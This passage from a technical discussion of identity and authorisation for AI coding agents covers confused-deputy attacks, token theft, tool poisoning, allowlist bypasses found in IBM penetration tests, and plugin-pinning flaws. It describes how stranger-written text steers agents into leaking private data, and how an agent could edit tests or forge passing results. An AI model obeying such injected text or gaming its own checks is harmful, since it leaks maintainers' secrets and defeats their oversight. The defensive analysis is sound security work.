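Most services authenticate programs by bearer token, a string that works for anyone who presents it. If someone copies the package's publishing token from a log, the registry will authenticate the thief as the release job and authorise the upload, even though both checks are working as designed. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, says that bearer tokens and static API keys "do not prove identity". It adds that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. Coding agents routinely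 read all three.

One remedy is to tie the token to a key. Under a standard called DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession), the program keeps a private key and signs a fresh proof with each request. The service refuses the token without a matching proof, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a small authorisation service on a similar principle and attacked it themselves. A stolen token worked only if the attacker could also present the victim program's identity. They list this as a design assumption, not a flaw. It is a large assumption for an agent with a command shell, because whoever steers the agent may be able to use both the key and the token.

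An attacker who can steer an agent doesn't need to steal its token. The agent presents its own token, with its own key, to the right service and requests something its account is allowed to do, but for the attacker's purpose. Gallo (2026) writes in *Proof-of-Continuity* that restricting who may present a token "constrains transport, not causality".

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 and named it the "confused deputy". His example, which Gallo retells, is a Fortran compiler installed in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write there because it kept usage statistics in a file called STAT. It also let users choose a file for debugging output, and one user chose BILL, a billing file in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the file.

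Gallo states the condition formally. Let U be a user, D a deputy, and (o, r) a privilege to perform operation o on resource r. A confused deputy occurs when

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U)
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)
3. U sends a request to D
4. as a consequence, D performs (o, r)

Taken literally, the definition also covers legitimate behaviour. Each time the user ran the compiler, it wrote to STAT, which the user could not do directly. This meets all four conditions, even though the compiler was doing its job. Gallo resolves this by letting Priv(U) include operations that U is entitled to cause as well as those U may perform. Users were entitled to cause an entry in STAT but not to cause BILL to be overwritten. The owner therefore has to decide what each kind of requester may cause the deputy to do, which lists of direct permissions seldom include.

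Suppose the package's maintainers keep reports of unfixed security holes in a private repository and give the triage agent read access so that it can spot duplicates. A stranger posts a public issue, and the agent follows instructions in it and quotes one of the private reports in its reply. The stranger isn't allowed to read the reports, but the agent is, and it reads and publishes one in response to the request in the issue. GitHub correctly authenticates the agent and finds that it has permission both to read the report and to post the reply. GitLost, the attack described earlier that extracted private code through a public issue, has the same structure.

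The classical remedy is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a filename. A user who has no capability for BILL cannot provide one, so the compiler cannot confuse the user's permission with its own. Agents do nearly the opposite when they read a repository's name in a text and look it up with a token that covers everything they can read.

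Gallo extends the remedy to chains of several steps. The request that starts a chain carries a set of privileges C₀, and every later step must be a proven continuation of the one before and may only keep or shrink the set:

C_{i+1} ⊆ C_i, and therefore C_n ⊆ C₀

Suppose a stranger's issue starts a run with two privileges, reading public issues and obtaining one label from an approved list. Access to the private reports is not in C₀, the run's starting set of privileges, so no later step can reach them, even if the agent's account could in other runs.

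The rule protects less when a maintainer triggers the run. C₀ is then whatever the maintainer granted, and the stranger's text arrives later as data. If the agent obeys that text, it is still continuing the maintainer's chain, so the rule blocks only actions outside the maintainer's grant and does not detect that a stranger chose the action. Gallo also assumes that nobody can forge the link between two steps, and leaves how to build such links to separate work.

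The maintainers can compensate by basing the agent's privileges on whose text it will read. If a run includes a stranger's issue, the agent can do only what a stranger is allowed to make it do, even if a maintainer started the run. This is easy for labelling. For bug fixing, the maintainers would have to accept that anyone with a free account may cause the agent to push a branch, which is tolerable as long as a pushed branch cannot by itself change a release or run with valuable credentials.

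### Borrowed, own and delegated identities

An agent can act under a person's identity, under its own, or with a token that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for.

| | Borrowed from a person | The agent's own | Delegated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent can reach | Everything the person can | Whatever the owner gives the account | A part of what the person may do, ideally for one task |
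| What the service's log shows | Only the person | Only the agent | The agent and the person |
| How the owner stops it | By replacing the person's credentials | By disabling one account | By disabling the agent or withdrawing one grant |
| Main weakness | Nobody can separate the two afterwards | One account serves many requesters, as Hardy's compiler did | Every service has to understand and check both names |

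Borrowing existing credentials is the quickest option to set up. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal and company credentials, and that agents on a developer's own computer often run under that developer's account. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them inherit human credentials. Practice may have changed since, but on those figures most organisations could not tell from their logs whether an agent or a person had acted.

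An agent can also obtain its user's credentials after the owner has stopped agents from borrowing them. NIST points out that some protocols let an agent stop and ask its user for more information, which is useful when a task is unclear. An agent can use the same channel to ask for a password, and if the user types one in, the agent can impersonate the user again.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Giving an agent its own account is much better than having it use a maintainer's, but the account doesn't show on whose behalf a request is made. If the triage agent answers both maintainers and strangers under one account with one set of permissions, a stranger could get it to use permissions meant for maintainers, which is known as the confused deputy problem. A delegated token can narrow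 the permissions for each requester.

### Token exchange, workload identity and MCP

OAuth, the usual standard for delegation on the web, lets a program obtain limited access to a service without the user's password. An extension called token exchange covers the case in which one party acts for another. Suppose a maintainer asks the agent to comment on an issue. The agent sends an authorisation server a token that represents the maintainer and a credential that proves which agent it is. The server checks that this agent may act for this person, then issues a new token with the maintainer as its subject and the agent as its actor. A well-configured server makes the new token short-lived and limits it to commenting on one service. The service can then check both names when it authorises the request, and log them.

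Whether token exchange narrows permissions depends on the configuration. Dantuluri and Sundi rate it as fully able to record a chain of delegation but only partly able to ensure that each step reduces the permissions. A server can copy all the maintainer's rights into the new token, which gives the agent too much power even though the delegation is clearly recorded.

The agent also needs a way to prove which agent it is without a permanent password that somebody could copy. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) issues identities to workloads (running programs or containers). Its companion software, SPIRE, checks properties of the program requesting an identity, then gives the program a short-lived signed document that renews automatically. WIMSE, an effort at the internet's main standards body, builds on this so that identities work across companies' systems. CI services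 can similarly give their jobs short-lived identities.

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained weights), the agent (a model with particular instructions and tools), the workload (one running copy) and the delegated identity (what somebody has authorised it to do for them). SPIFFE authenticates the workload. It can prove that a request comes from the maintainers' own container, but the container keeps the same identity after the agent inside reads a hostile issue, so the identity can't show whether that issue influenced the request.

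The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data services, and its authorisation rules build on OAuth. According to Dantuluri and Sundi's summary of the 28 July 2026 revision, the tool's server must verify the agent's token itself, and each token is valid only for the server it was issued for. If the package's agent connects to an issue tracker and a documentation service, a malicious documentation service cannot use the token it receives to access the tracker. The revision does not require permissions to be narrowed when one agent delegates to another, nor does it record who started a chain of agents. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore rate MCP as partly protected against token theft and unprotected against the confused deputy.

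### Claims of authority inside a message

A stranger can write "I maintain this project and have approved the change" in a comment, so the sentence doesn't prove either claim. A model may still treat it as a real approval, especially if it includes a maintainer's name and the project's usual wording. Some projects leave approval markers in comments for their agents, and a stranger can copy those just as easily.

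Putting the author's name and role above each comment in the prompt helps when nobody is forging them, but a stranger can imitate that heading in the body of a comment, and the model receives both as text. The program around the model should take the author from the hosting service's record, look up that account's permissions, and decide in ordinary code whether the comment may count as an instruction. It should also take approvals from the service's own approval record.

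Checking an account's identity is not enough if the text can change after the check. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes this flaw, among several others, in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in GitHub workflows. The action checked the account that triggered a run, but the text could then change before the agent read it. Anthropic fixed this by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the run was triggered.

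### A check that trusted any automated account

Claude Code Action is one of the few actions that check who started them, and RyotaK's main finding was a fault in that check. By default, the action is supposed to run only for accounts with write access to the repository. It looked up the permission for a person's account, but approved any account belonging to a GitHub App, the kind that automated services use, without checking its permission.

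An account's type does not show that this project's administrators installed the app or gave it any permission, although administrators usually do install the apps that are active in their repositories. A further check in the action confirmed with GitHub that the account belonged to a person, but it ran in only one of the action's two modes. In the other, agent mode, an outsider's text could reach an agent whose owner believed that only trusted people could start it.

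RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, reported the fault on 12 January 2026. Anthropic fixed it four days later by adding the missing check to agent mode, so that apps can no longer start the action by default. RyotaK published the details in June and says Anthropic had fixed the reported vulnerabilities in version 1.0.94. Anthropic rated them 7.8 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. The rating reflects how much access this one check protected. By default the agent could write to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. The action's own repository used the same kind of workflow, so a successful attacker could have reached the projects that depend on the action.

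Refusing all apps is cruder than looking up each one's permissions, but it fails safely. An owner who wants a particular bot to start the agent should allow that bot by name. The new check establishes only that GitHub has registered the account as a user's, so an agent that uses a person's account will pass.

### One agent passing on another's request

Suppose the maintainers add a second agent that fixes bugs and may push branches. The triage agent, which may only label and comment, sends it the message "Please fix issue 40 as described." The fixing agent can verify that the triage agent sent the message. But if it trusts the content for that reason, a stranger whose text steered the triage agent can also steer the fixing agent and use its permission to push branches, even though authentication succeeded at each step.

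Token exchange can record such a chain by nesting one actor inside another, but the receiving service must still decide what the record permits. Under Gallo's rule, the fixing agent could do for this request only what the triage agent's original run could have caused. That is safe, but the fixing agent could not do its job unless the maintainers had included pushing a branch in the original grant. If they had not, the triage agent can pass along only the issue number, and a maintainer can start the fix. In either case, the fixing agent should treat the issue as a stranger's text, since forwarding does not change who wrote it.

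Dantuluri and Sundi tested 2,000 randomised scenarios with 8,100 possible actions and found that a compromised sub-agent holding a broad bearer token could take all 8,100. Behind their authorisation service, which narrows permissions, it could take 1.5 on average. The difference is largely due to their defining the broad token as covering every action. Their more useful observation is that the number of actions allowed by the service depends on the task and does not grow with the size of the organisation. The service took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, so speed is a poor reason to omit such checks. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

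The service reportedly blocks confused deputy attacks by refusing actions outside the delegated task, so it cannot stop misuse of the actions that the task allows. For example, an agent that may comment on issue 40 can still post a comment there that an attacker wrote.

### Standards in late 2026

No single standard covers the whole path from a person's request to an agent's action. Otsuka and colleagues concluded this in April 2026, as did Dantuluri and Sundi in August, after checking nine standards against eight requirements.

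| Standard | What it provides | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Limited access without the user's password | Reliable delegation beyond one step |
| Token exchange | A record of who acts for whom | Guaranteed narrowing; binding the token to its holder |
| SPIFFE | A short-lived identity for a running program | What that program may do |
| DPoP | A token that is useless without its key | Whose request caused the token's use |
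| MCP authorisation | Tokens valid for one server | Narrowing and provenance between agents |
| Macaroons and Biscuit | Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen | Key renewal; full binding to the holder |

The individual ratings are the researchers' readings of the specifications, and Dantuluri and Sundi's are not fully consistent. One of their tables gives MCP partial credit for key renewal and revocation and none for audit, while another reverses all three. Their main finding, which is more reliable, is that each component exists but no standard profile combines them so that every delegation produces a token that is narrower, short-lived, bound to the receiving agent, and checked outside the model. They also examined three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none met any of the eight requirements by default, so developers who use them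 have to add the checks themselves.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is trying to fill part of this gap. In February, its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, how to handle delegation, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. Its initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, which a public package encounters whenever a stranger's agent opens a pull request. In March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, answered a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agents and wrote that the identity layer agents rely on is "still maturing".

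On 27 October, Booth (2026) and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles require an agent's identity to be distinct from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter. Under the principles, preventing the confused deputy problem requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. NIST acknowledges that current standards do not meet every principle.

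The principles are guidance, and the implementation guide is still to come. In November, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of public comments and still listed the project description as future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US agencies have had to use for AI since a September executive order.)

Specialists disagree about whether to adapt existing standards or start again. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said respondents were divided but more of them favoured adapting. Otsuka and colleagues want to design from first principles. They argue that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model may respond differently to the same input. That is true,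 but a credential can be useful without guaranteeing behaviour, as a passport is to border officials. Their case is stronger for long chains of delegation across several companies, where no deployed standard lets the last service verify the whole chain. The package has one hosting service and two agents, so existing standards are adequate for it.

### What identity provides against injection

Stronger identity does not prevent prompt injection, but it helps with what happens afterwards. An agent with a hardware-protected key and a correctly formed delegated token is as likely to follow a hostile instruction as one with a password in a text file.

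If the agent has its own account, the maintainers can attribute actions to it and separate them from their own work. The hosting service must keep this record, because a steered agent's explanation of its actions may be false. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, likewise calls what an agent says about itself a claim and not evidence. Parnes, who co-founded a security company, also criticises October guidance from NIST and two other US agencies for leaving identity and tokens out of the layers it tells defenders to monitor. This record identifies the agent but not the text that steered it, so the maintainers also need to keep what the agent read in each run.

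A separate identity also lets the maintainers give the agent narrower permissions. The hosting service attaches permissions to accounts, so if the agent uses the account of a maintainer who needs to push to the main branch, the maintainers cannot stop the agent from pushing there too.

Revocation works best against theft. A stolen token that expires after ten minutes gives the thief at most ten minutes, while a permanent key works until somebody notices the theft. But a steered agent that is still running can obtain a new token when the old one expires. To stop it, the maintainers have to disable the agent's identity, which they can do without hesitation only if no person or release job also depends on that identity.

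## Untrusted tools: what the agent can reach and what reaches it

An agent acts through tools, whichever identity it holds. The package's triage agent has tools that read issues, post comments and fetch CI job logs, and it reads the text each tool returns before choosing its next action. A call can do too much if the tool or the credential behind it is more powerful than the task requires. The returned text can also be hostile, as can the tool's own description and code, and narrowing the tool's permissions doesn't make its results safe to obey.

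*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, arranges the parties to a tool call in a hierarchy of five layers. From top to bottom, these are the human user, the operator who deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the endpoints, which are the services and programs that carry out the calls. Authority should pass down this hierarchy and shrink on the way, but text also travels up it. For example, the user may allow the agent to read an email inbox, but anyone who knows the address can put text in it.

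### Ambient authority and capabilities

Ambient authority is authority that a program has because of where it runs. If a container holds a cloud key, a deployment token and a registry password, every command the agent runs there can use all three, whatever the command is for. Goel's example is an agent that can open cloud storage while it processes a stranger's files because its container holds Amazon credentials, although nobody decided that reading code should include that access.

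A capability, the classical remedy for the confused deputy problem, permits one operation on one object. For example, the program around the agent could give it a reference that allows one comment on issue 40. The agent cannot use that reference to comment on issue 41 or read a private repository, so a stranger's request for either fails even if the model tries to comply.

Surapani and colleagues point out that a capability for a whole email service still grants far too much access. They also found no agent framework that applies the discipline from the user's request through to the final service. Owners can get part of the benefit by removing credentials from the agent's environment. In Goel's small experiment, this reduced the number of runs that leaked a secret from ten out of ten to zero, and the agent still completed its task every time.

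### How two harmless tools leak a secret

Suppose a maintainer asks the agent to explain, in a comment on issue 40, why last night's build failed. Only maintainers can open the package's job logs, but the agent is allowed to read them to diagnose failures. It fetches the log and posts a comment that quotes the lines around the error. One of those lines contains a registry token, which the failing step printed with its error message.

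Each tool looked harmless when the maintainers approved it. The log reader cannot change or send anything, and the comment tool cannot read anything secret. Together they can publish the token, even without an attacker. A stranger who can steer the agent could also ask it to quote a particular log.

The maintainers could have the agent read logs and post public comments in separate runs, but then it could not explain the failure where people are discussing it. Alternatively, once the agent has read a log, they could allow it to post only the name of the failed step and a link that only maintainers can open. Enforcing this restriction requires something outside the model to track what the agent has read.

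### How an enforcement point decides one call

A policy enforcement point is a reference monitor that every tool call has to pass through. For the comment on issue 40, it would work as follows.

1. It looks up the tool. This run may post comments, so the check continues. It would refuse a tool that is not on the run's list.
2. It checks the arguments. The comment is addressed to issue 40 in the package's own repository, which is the issue the maintainer named.
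3. It looks up who delegated the task. The hosting service's record shows that a maintainer started the run, and maintainers may cause the agent to comment. If a stranger had started it, the run would have a smaller grant.
4. It checks where the data came from. The agent wrote the comment after reading a private log, and the policy forbids sending private data to a public page.
5. It refuses the call, gives the agent a reason so that it can try the restricted form, and records the decision where the agent cannot change it.

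The call passes the first three checks, so a policy that covers only tools, arguments and people would have published the token.

The origin of data also matters when untrusted text steers an action. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The enforcement point allows the assistant to read the calendar and labels the invitations untrusted. It then blocks the salary lookup and the email without having to recognise the invitation as an attack, because neither action is part of the task and untrusted text prompted both.

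Nobody can tell which parts of the input a model used, so the safe rule, as in TaintAWI, is to give the model's output every label the input carried. Once the agent reads one private log, everything it writes afterwards counts as private, and many useful calls fail. CaMeL reduces this problem by keeping each value and its label in an ordinary program, but it requires a plan in advance.

The location of an enforcement point determines which of these checks it can make. An enforcement point inside the program that runs the agent has access to the task and the history of the run, but the agent bypasses it by reaching a service another way. One at the service is hard to bypass, but it usually receives only a valid token and a request. In the calendar case, an email gateway with only that information would have to refuse all mail to outside addresses or let the salary details through. Surapani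 and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places. The package's hosting service already provides the checks at the service, and the maintainers would have to add those inside the program that runs the agent.

### Progent: rules that a model writes and a solver checks

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents and evaluates a system that enforces rules on which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions, such as a particular recipient. Progent checks each call against these rules without using a language model. It applies the matching "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and refuses any call that no rule allows.

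Writing a new policy for every task would be too much work for a person, so a language model does it. It drafts the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text, and it may propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

that is, if it allows nothing that the old one refused. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can hold together, checks this condition. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes as many permissions as it adds. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, and Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

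In the Progent paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The agent needs new permissions for this, so the change is an expansion. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, Progent limits messages to that name without asking, because this is a narrowing. One of the recent emails then asks the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model that maintains the policy is fooled and proposes a rule to allow this, the solver reports another expansion. Both expansions came from text in an email, and the solver cannot tell which one the user wanted, so it only ensures that somebody or something has to decide whether to allow each one.

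With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another collection of agent tasks with attacks, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful as before. Progent also lowered the rate for models that resist injection better. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the AgentDojo rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

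Those headline figures barely measure the effect of monotonic confinement, because the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The guarantee covers only unapproved expansions, so the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. It evidently wrote them well, since the first policy alone brought the rate down to 2.5%. Refusing all expansions gave a somewhat lower rate than approving them all, and careful human review brought it to zero.

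Progent doesn't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. In the example, the rule for Slack messages fixes the recipient but not the text, so the message could contain anything the agent has read. A similar rule for the package would allow the comment that quotes the token. Progent can also run between an existing agent and its tool servers, but in that mode it cannot check tools built into the agent, such as the shell that coding agents often have.

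### Requirements that no system fully meets

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements for authorising agents and compare them with ten families of mechanisms.

| Requirement | What it means | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributability | Every call traces back to the person who delegated it | Tracing a chain across organisations |
| Explicit delegation | A written grant lists operations, resources, recipients and duration | Turning a request in ordinary language into such a grant |
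| Attenuation | No step passes on more authority than it received | Proof that an unrelated system can check |
| Aggregation bounds | A limit on what the agent may learn or reveal by combining permitted calls | Any mechanism that ties this limit to the task |
| Temporal validity | Authority ends when the task does, even if the token is still valid | Withdrawing authority from sub-agents and pending calls |
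| Runtime enforcement | An independent component can stop each call | A standard that ensures every framework uses one |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Reliable records connect each action to a person | Matching records held by different organisations |

The reviewers single out aggregation bounds as the largest gap, because no family of mechanisms meets that requirement more than partially. The ratings are judgements, but two of the reviewers rated all 70 combinations separately and at first disagreed on nine.

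*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a later survey, describes systems that partly address the gap by checking sequences of calls. One, Bounded Agents, keeps a history of each session and refuses prohibited combinations. It could stop the package's agent from posting freely after reading a log, if the maintainers had thought to prohibit that combination. Aggregation is harder to control when no pair of calls is obviously dangerous. For example, an assistant might infer a private relationship from a calendar, a location history and a contact list, although none of them records it.

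Surapani and colleagues suggest that an owner with one agent in one organisation can postpone aggregation bounds because the delegation chain is short. That reasoning makes sense for attenuation, which concerns what one step passes to the next, but less so for aggregation, since the package's agent leaked a token with no delegation beyond the first step. A small project should at least list which of its tools can read private data and which can publish.

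### Why a general shell defeats a tool list

A list of tools limits an agent because the owner knows roughly what each tool can do. A general shell accepts a program as its argument, so it can do the work of every other tool on the list and of many the owner left off. Writing rules to restrict its arguments would require predicting what a program will do from its text, and an attacker can write the same program in many ways.

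*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two penetration tests, one of which examined an attempt at such rules. In a penetration test, testers attack a system with its owner's permission. IBM researchers carried out both tests in 2025 on proprietary products. The first product was an assistant that finds bugs in GitHub repositories and proposes fixes when a developer tags an issue. The testers had its source code and attacked a copy in an isolated environment. They considered an attacker who could only read the code and open issues, and another who could change the repository.

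The assistant's terminal tool accepted only commands from an approved list and refused certain options. The developers built the list from commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, leaving out those they considered dangerous. But some ordinary utilities on the list have little-known features that start other programs. The filter also didn't check for forbidden patterns when a command matched the approved list. An attacker who could only open issues was therefore able to run any code on the host once a developer had tagged the issue.

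The damage then spread because the container was poorly isolated. From inside it, the testers could connect to an outside server and reach cloud storage containing copies of other repositories that used the assistant. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

The testers also found that when an error report in an issue contradicted the repository, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. An attacker could invent an error and get the assistant to edit its own working copy to match, which influenced the fix it proposed. This attack did not depend on running arbitrary code, and a better command filter would not have prevented it, because the assistant was meant to edit files.

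The second product let users build agents with a Python interpreter and custom tools. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote access, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The testers could also run code through a debugging page without involving the model. The container again allowed unrestricted outgoing connections, and it held internal certificates and files from earlier sessions.

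Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are, and their models are now old. However, most of the failures were in filters and containers, which a stronger model does not fix. In February 2026 the researchers examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and found many more defences, including sandboxes and allowlists at several levels. Its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default, with the user's privileges, and its overlapping rules were easy to misconfigure.

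Even without a shell, the bug-fixing agent can run any program it writes, because it has to run the test suite and can edit the tests. It is therefore safer for the package's maintainers to assume that the agent can run any code and to restrict the machine. Eykholt and colleagues recommend an unprivileged account, an image without secrets, and outgoing connections only to named services. If the container also starts empty for every run, nothing from one stranger's issue can carry over to the next run.

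Such a sandbox limits what the code can reach, but it does not check whether a permitted action suits the task. If the container is allowed to connect to the hosting service to push a branch, the sandbox allows any push, so the enforcement point and the hosting service still have to check each one.

### Descriptions, plugins and pins

Tools are also a supply chain. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. An owner who installs a tool accepts both its code and its description, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool.

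A tool's description can contain an injection. The security company Invariant Labs drew attention to this attack in 2025 and called it tool poisoning. Unlike a hostile search result, a poisoned description enters the agent's input before the agent has called any tool. It can also affect how the agent uses other tools. For example, the description of a formatting tool with no permissions could contain an instruction to include a private log in the agent's next comment. If the agent followed it, the comment tool would post the log. The check on the origin of the comment's data would prevent this, even though checking the formatting tool's own calls would not.

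Tool descriptions can mislead without containing hidden instructions. Surapani and colleagues mention descriptions that omit who can receive a message and descriptions that predate changes to the tool's code. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart.

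The review recommends recording a tool's source, version and a hash of its description, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. If the hash changes, the owner reviews the tool again. Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, a scheme in which providers sign their tool definitions. A signature proves who published a description and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest provider can sign a poisoned one.

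Plugins carry greater risk because they bring code and instructions into the agent's own environment. Red Hat (2026) examined Claude Code plugins in August and reported that every component runs with all of the user's permissions and without a sandbox. This extends ambient authority to whoever maintains the plugin. A plugin may also include skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. Red Hat found no automated defence against a harmful instruction inside an otherwise legitimate skill.

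Pinning is the usual protection against harmful updates. A user who pins a plugin records the identifier of a version they have reviewed and installs only that version. Git, which stores most repositories, computes the identifier of each saved version, or commit, from its contents. Changing the code changes the identifier, so the installer can detect a substitution if it checks.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes a flaw in this check that affected Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents treated the pinned identifier as a name to look up, and whoever controlled the plugin's repository could attach that name to different code. The agent then fetched that code, while the pin still appeared to work. *2 Shell 2 Furious*, a timeline of vulnerabilities with similar names, dates the disclosure to 17 September 2026. Fixes were available for only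 some versions when Digital Matters published its account on 6 October, so users should check their agent's current release notes.

The boundary failed between the plugin's publisher and the user who had reviewed one version of the plugin. An installer can restore that boundary by computing the identifier of the code it receives and refusing to run the code unless the identifier matches that of the reviewed version. This does not protect the user if the reviewed version was already harmful.

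Red Hat's article says that plugin updates have no version pinning, which is hard to reconcile with an attack on pins. It may be describing the default, where reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is on the main branch that day. In either case, the user runs code that nobody has checked. Red Hat warns of the same problem in CI, where a workflow that refers to a GitHub action by branch runs whatever that branch contains, often with a token that can write to the repository.

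### Asking a person before each call

Many agents ask their user to approve a call before they make it. Approval can catch mistakes that written policy misses, because a person may know that an action is wrong even when no rule forbids it. The agent that tried to renew a software subscription broke no spending rule, but someone in the finance department would probably have stopped it. Progent's best result, with no successful attacks, also came from human review, but the conditions were favourable because the reviewer examined every policy and removed any rule that seemed inappropriate.

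In practice, people may stop reading the requests they approve. If one call in 5,000 is harmful and a maintainer approves 100 a day, she will work for about 50 days, on average, before a harmful one appears. By then she has good reason to expect the next call to be fine. Goel warns of approval fatigue, as do Surapani and colleagues, but neither paper measures it, so it remains uncertain how many requests a person can review properly. Surapani and colleagues call the right frequency of requests an open research question.

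The evidence is firmer that an attentive person can approve the wrong thing. The GitHub assistant's makers told the IBM testers that anyone who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." But the testers could hide instructions in an issue so that the page looked harmless to the developer while the assistant received the full text. The developer didn't know what the assistant would read or what it would then do. Asking for approval more often would not have helped unless the requests included that information.

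Surapani and colleagues propose reserving human approval for a few actions with serious consequences and making each request easy to understand. A useful request shows the operation, its target and arguments, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced it. The person can then approve it once, narrow it, edit it or refuse. Fixed rules decide first, so the person reviews specific exceptions rather than every action. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

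Their list of serious actions includes payments, deletions, deployments, permission changes and all external messages. Treating every external message as serious does not suit the package, whose triage agent writes to strangers all day. If a maintainer had to approve every comment, she would soon approve them without reading them. The agent could instead apply labels and post standard replies freely, but ask for approval to post its own wording once it has read a private log. The request should show the exact comment and identify the log, and the enforcement point should post only the text the maintainer approved.

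## A separate identity for CI

An enforcement point can refuse a tool call, but it does not control what happens after a call it allows. When the agent pushes a branch, the hosting service starts the package's CI pipeline, and the pipeline runs the agent's code with whatever credentials its jobs hold. Restricting the agent's tools therefore protects the publishing token only if the code running in those jobs cannot access it.

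Moving an agent's change from proposal to release involves three identities. The agent uses a proposing identity to push branches and open pull requests. The jobs that build the change and run its tests use a testing identity. The job that publishes the package uses a releasing identity, which the registry recognises. A small project can easily end up with one identity for all three, for example if a maintainer stores a personal token as a secret and uses it for the agent, the tests and the releases.

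### The argument for separation

The case for keeping these identities apart has three premises:

1. Whoever steers the agent can do whatever the agent's identity may do.
2. A check constrains a party only if that party cannot perform, alter or forge it.
3. An agent that shares an identity with a check can do at least one of these things.

It follows that a check running under the agent's identity does not constrain whoever steers the agent.

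The first premise is true of an agent with a shell, because a program in the same container can usually read the agent's token and use it directly. It overstates the authority of an agent that can only return one of five labels to a program that holds the token. It also leaves out the authority an agent has through whatever it can make the CI pipeline do.

In the second premise, an agent performs a check if it approves its own pull request, alters one if it edits the tests or the workflow, and forges one if it reports a pass for tests that never ran. The premise also covers evidence that anyone can verify. If an agent submits a formal proof that its code never reads past the end of an array, the maintainers can accept the proof without trusting the agent, but the program that verifies the proof is then the check, and the premise applies to that program. Deterrence is a better counterexample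 among people, because an employee who could forge a test result may hold back for fear of losing her job, but a stranger who steers an agent from a free account risks only the account.

Whether the third premise is true depends on what counts as sharing an identity. One GitHub account can have several tokens with different permissions, and an agent with a narrow token does not gain the permissions of a broader token on the same account. The premise is true when the agent can use or obtain the credential that the check uses. If a test job's credential allows it to report results, an agent with the same credential can report a pass itself, and the hosting service will receive a valid report from the expected identity. Even with separate tokens, a shared account makes it harder to tell from the log who acted and complicates revocation, as it does when an agent uses a maintainer's account.

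### When CI runs the agent's code

The argument shows that a shared identity is unsafe, but not that separate identities are safe. A sceptic could object that giving CI a different account name does not separate it from the agent, because CI exists to run code the agent wrote. If an attacker steers the agent into adding a hostile test to its pull request, the test job runs that test and the attacker is then acting as CI.

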